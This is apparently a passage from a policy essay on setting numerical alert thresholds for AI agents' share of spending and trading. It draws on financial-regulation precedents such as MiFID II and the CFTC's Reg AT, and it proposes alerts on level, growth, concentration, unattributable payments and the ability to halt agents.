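A gap of less than one percentage point between estimates can move an alert by a year or more. Osmonbekov reports two estimates of the work AI agents do. PitchBook estimates that agents already handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work they could plausibly do, or about $200 billion. The startup Forsy estimates that agents produce $36 billion of value a year, or 0.18% of the same total. The two definitions probably differ, but a policymaker might have only these figures to go on. If the odds doubled every six months, an alert set at 1.5% would be about four months away on PitchBook's figure and 19 months away on Forsy's.

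Errors in the growth rate can matter even more. Suppose the measured share rises from 1% to 2% in six months, but each reading could be too high or too low by a quarter of its value. The odds might then be doubling every three and a half months or every 22 months. If a response takes two years and the level of concern is 20%, the right alert level could be anywhere from 0.2% to 11%.

A constant error distorts the estimated growth rate much less than it distorts the share itself. If a detector always misses half of agents' purchases, the measured share is half the true one, but it still doubles when the true share does. Estimating growth therefore depends mostly on keeping the method the same, but checking whether the share has reached an alert level also requires measuring the share accurately.

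Later data also change estimates of the credit gap. Josefine Quast tested the gap on 43 countries and found that each new quarter of data changes the estimated trend for earlier years. A regulator could therefore raise banks' capital buffer because of a large gap that later data shrink. These revisions led to decisions that were wrong in direction as well as size. Quast found that the change in the ratio over two years was more reliable. Once two years of data on AI agents exist, a two-year change would similarly be harder to misread than the gap from an estimated trend.

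Policymakers could handle the uncertainty by choosing which end of the range to use according to how burdensome the response would be. They could take a light step, such as asking wallet companies for monthly figures, once the highest plausible estimate crosses the threshold, and hold off on a more burdensome one, such as limiting what agents may spend, until the lowest plausible estimate crosses it. The monthly figures would also narrow the range before anyone had to decide on a spending limit.

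### Legal thresholds for automated trading

Regulators have set numerical thresholds for machine trading in financial markets, but these apply to individual firms and don't measure the machine share of a market. EU rules under MiFID II treat a firm's algorithmic trading as high-frequency if the firm uses fast connections to the exchange, its system decides on orders without human intervention, and it sends messages at a high enough rate. That rate is usually an average of at least two messages a second for one financial instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a trading venue. A firm that meets these conditions needs authorisation even if it trades only with its own money.

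A message rate is easy to compute from exchange records, and it identifies firms whose systems place a heavy load on the exchange. But it is a poor measure of economic weight, because so many of these firms' orders never lead to a trade. The same test applied to shopping agents would mostly identify those that retry failed requests.

The CFTC (2016) chose a test based on trading volume, after considering tests based on messages and on how long orders last, because completed trades set prices and transfer risk. Under its proposal, firms that averaged at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months would have had to meet extra requirements for testing, risk controls and record-keeping. The CFTC estimated that this would cover about 120 firms. Its first draft had no volume test. The CFTC expected that version to cover at most 420 firms, but some commenters thought it would cover thousands.

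Several details of the test would also suit a threshold for AI agents. Because the test used a six-month average, one busy week couldn't make a firm subject to the rules. A firm could leave the regime only after two six-month periods below the threshold, which kept firms near the line from repeatedly moving in and out. Companies under common control had to add their trading together, and a separate rule banned splitting trades between companies to stay below 20,000. A threshold for AI agents would need both rules, because opening a hundred wallets is much easier than setting up a hundred companies.

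Critics replied that any number would be arbitrary, that firms would adjust their trading to stay below it, and that even a small trader could disrupt a market. The CFTC answered the last point by proposing that brokers apply basic risk controls to all electronic trading they handled for firms below the threshold. The threshold would then determine only which firms had additional duties. This division seems sensible, since an AI agent with a small budget can still make a harmful mistake.

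The proposal failed mainly because of the duties attached to the threshold. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020) rejected three of them: registration for firms that held no customers' money, access to trading firms' source code without a subpoena, and detailed rules about which risk controls to use. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) gives the vote to withdraw as 3–2. On the same day, the commissioners voted 4–1 to propose broader principles that would require exchanges to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading. These principles did not single out automated trading, according to Mondaq's *CFTC considers new approach to regulation of electronic trading*. Anyone who sets a threshold for AI agents should therefore expect at least as much opposition to the duties it triggers as to the number itself.

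### Bots pass 50% of page requests

Round numbers attract attention but make poor thresholds. Osmonbekov reports that in March 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, predicted that bots would not pass half of web traffic until the end of 2027. On 3 June, when bots were making 57.2% of page requests, Prince said this had happened faster than he predicted (Hello Partner, 2026).

A company that trusted the March forecast and needed 18 months to prepare for a mostly automated web would have planned to start at the end of June 2026. According to Prince, the web was already mostly automated by then. Alerts based on a forecast date need a margin for errors this large.

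However, the date when bots pass half of traffic depends on which data series is used. Thales puts it in 2023. Cloudflare's earlier figures suggest that bots had passed half of page requests by the start of 2025, but bots were still well below half of all requests in the third quarter of 2026. If Prince's March forecast referred to all requests, it could still prove correct, or even too early.

Very little changed when bots passed 50% of web traffic, because a website pays about the same to serve bots at 49% of its traffic as at 51%. A threshold should mark a point where someone has a reason to act, such as the share at which serving bots costs a publisher more than its human visitors bring in.

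### Five kinds of alert

Policymakers can set thresholds for several features of machine activity besides its share. The triggers below are examples and would need adjusting for each market.

| Alert on | Example of a trigger | Main weakness | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | AI agents start 1.5% of online spending without approval | Depends on a disputed level of concern | Prepare legal powers |
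| Growth | The odds double in six months, twice in a row, from at least 0.1% | New labels or better detection can look like growth | Audit the count |
| Concentration | One company's agents make 5% of all purchases in a market | Misses rival agents that run on the same AI model | Require gradual software updates |
| Unattributable share | Nobody can identify who is responsible for 5% of disputed payments by value | Needs good records of disputes | Require wallets to verify owners |
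| Ability to halt | A wallet company fails to stop a test agent within ten minutes | A drill may be easier than a real emergency | Cap spending until a drill succeeds |

The growth alert needs a minimum share because tiny numbers can multiply without much consequence, as AI agents' web traffic did in 2025.

Concentration matters because one faulty update could affect every purchase that a popular agent makes. In late November 2026, Meta's Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network. That would have triggered an alert set to go off when one agent places half of all agent orders, but agents placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders. If Muse had a similar share of those agent orders, it placed about one in 11,600 Black Friday orders. Measuring each agent's share of all purchases avoids that false alarm.

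The unattributable share would probably be high from the start on blockchains, where ASPERN could match very few paying addresses to a named agent. But an unnamed address isn't necessarily a problem if the payment is for a cent and nobody disputes it. Counting only disputed payments, weighted by value, would show how often a missing name leaves someone with a loss.

Measuring the ability to halt automated agents requires a test instead of a count. A regulator could, without warning, ask each large wallet company to stop a test agent's payments and record how long it took. Similarly, an insurer could switch off its claims-settlement software for a day and see whether staff could still do the work. Moon and Boudreaux warn that an organisation may lose the skills it needs to take back control. A company might pass the test in its first year of automation and fail it five years later, after its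 experienced staff had left, even if the machine share had stayed the same.

### Preparing the response in advance

The slowest measures have to start first under the response-time calculation. This complicates the seemingly natural approach of responding to a growing share with mild measures first and strong ones later. The next table assumes a 20% level of concern and odds that double every six months.

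| Response | Time it takes | Start when the share reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a year of data, then pass a law | 3 years | 0.4% |
| Pass a law | 2 years | 1.5% |
| Use existing powers after a year's notice | 1 year | 5.9% |
| Cap agents' spending by emergency order | 1 month | 18.2% |

Few legislatures would pass a law on spending by AI agents because of a share of 1.5%, but they could pass one whose powers take effect only at a higher share. Bank regulators already have the power to require the extra capital buffer, which can stay at zero for years. They announce increases up to 12 months ahead so that banks can prepare, but can lower the buffer immediately. A law with dormant powers over AI agents would similarly postpone the main decision from a share of 1.5% to one of about 5.9%, when the evidence should be much better.

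Policymakers also need to plan for the public reaction. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. An announcement that AI agents had crossed a "danger level" could lead shoppers to stop using them, or companies to rush out their own agents before new rules arrived. Publishing the threshold and the planned response together, well before the share reaches the threshold, would make the announcement less surprising. It would also give companies time to manipulate the number, so figures that are hard to fake are preferable.

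### What regulators watch now

Financial regulators have begun to monitor AI, but mostly by asking firms how they use it. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, British financial firms described only 2% of their AI uses as making fully autonomous decisions. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the largest economies, published a report in October 2025 on how authorities could track AI adoption. One of its main concerns was that many firms depend on the same few suppliers, which is similar to the concern behind the concentration alert.

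ESMA has gone furthest on trading algorithms. In a February 2026 briefing, it asks national regulators to check firms' controls on orders before they reach the market, how firms test and govern their algorithms, and whether they outsource them. The briefing is not binding, and ESMA says it may be updated as technology develops.

These exercises help find weak controls at particular firms, but they reveal much less about how much AI agents do, because they count uses of AI instead of transactions. None commits a regulator to act when AI agents reach a stated share of payments or trading. ESMA and the Bank of England could fill part of the gap by asking the largest firms how many transactions their AI systems started last month without anyone's approval, and how quickly the firms could stop them.

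### Harmless automation

A sceptic could point out that a high machine share has often been harmless. People in Britain have paid bills by direct debit for decades, and algorithms have long carried out most American currency futures trading. An alert set at 1.5% would have gone off long ago in both cases, and a government that responded by restricting direct debits would have made bills harder to pay for no good reason.

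This is a strong objection to acting on the level alone. But direct debits are safe for reasons that the other alerts would detect. The payee is a known company, the customer can cancel the instruction, and the bank refunds payments taken in error. The alerts on unattributable payments and the ability to halt could therefore have stayed off however many bills people paid this way. Similarly, currency futures trade on exchanges that can identify each firm and pause the market. An AI agent that chooses its own suppliers and pays from an unnamed wallet has neither kind of protection.

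*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues for patience on the related ground that people will understand a slow problem better once it has begun and can respond then. Whether they can depends on how fast the change is compared with the response. Algorithms took a decade to go from 39% to 72% of turnover in Indian stock futures, which left plenty of time to write rules. If the ratio of AI agents' share of activity to everyone else's doubled every six months, their share would rise from 39% to 72% in a year.
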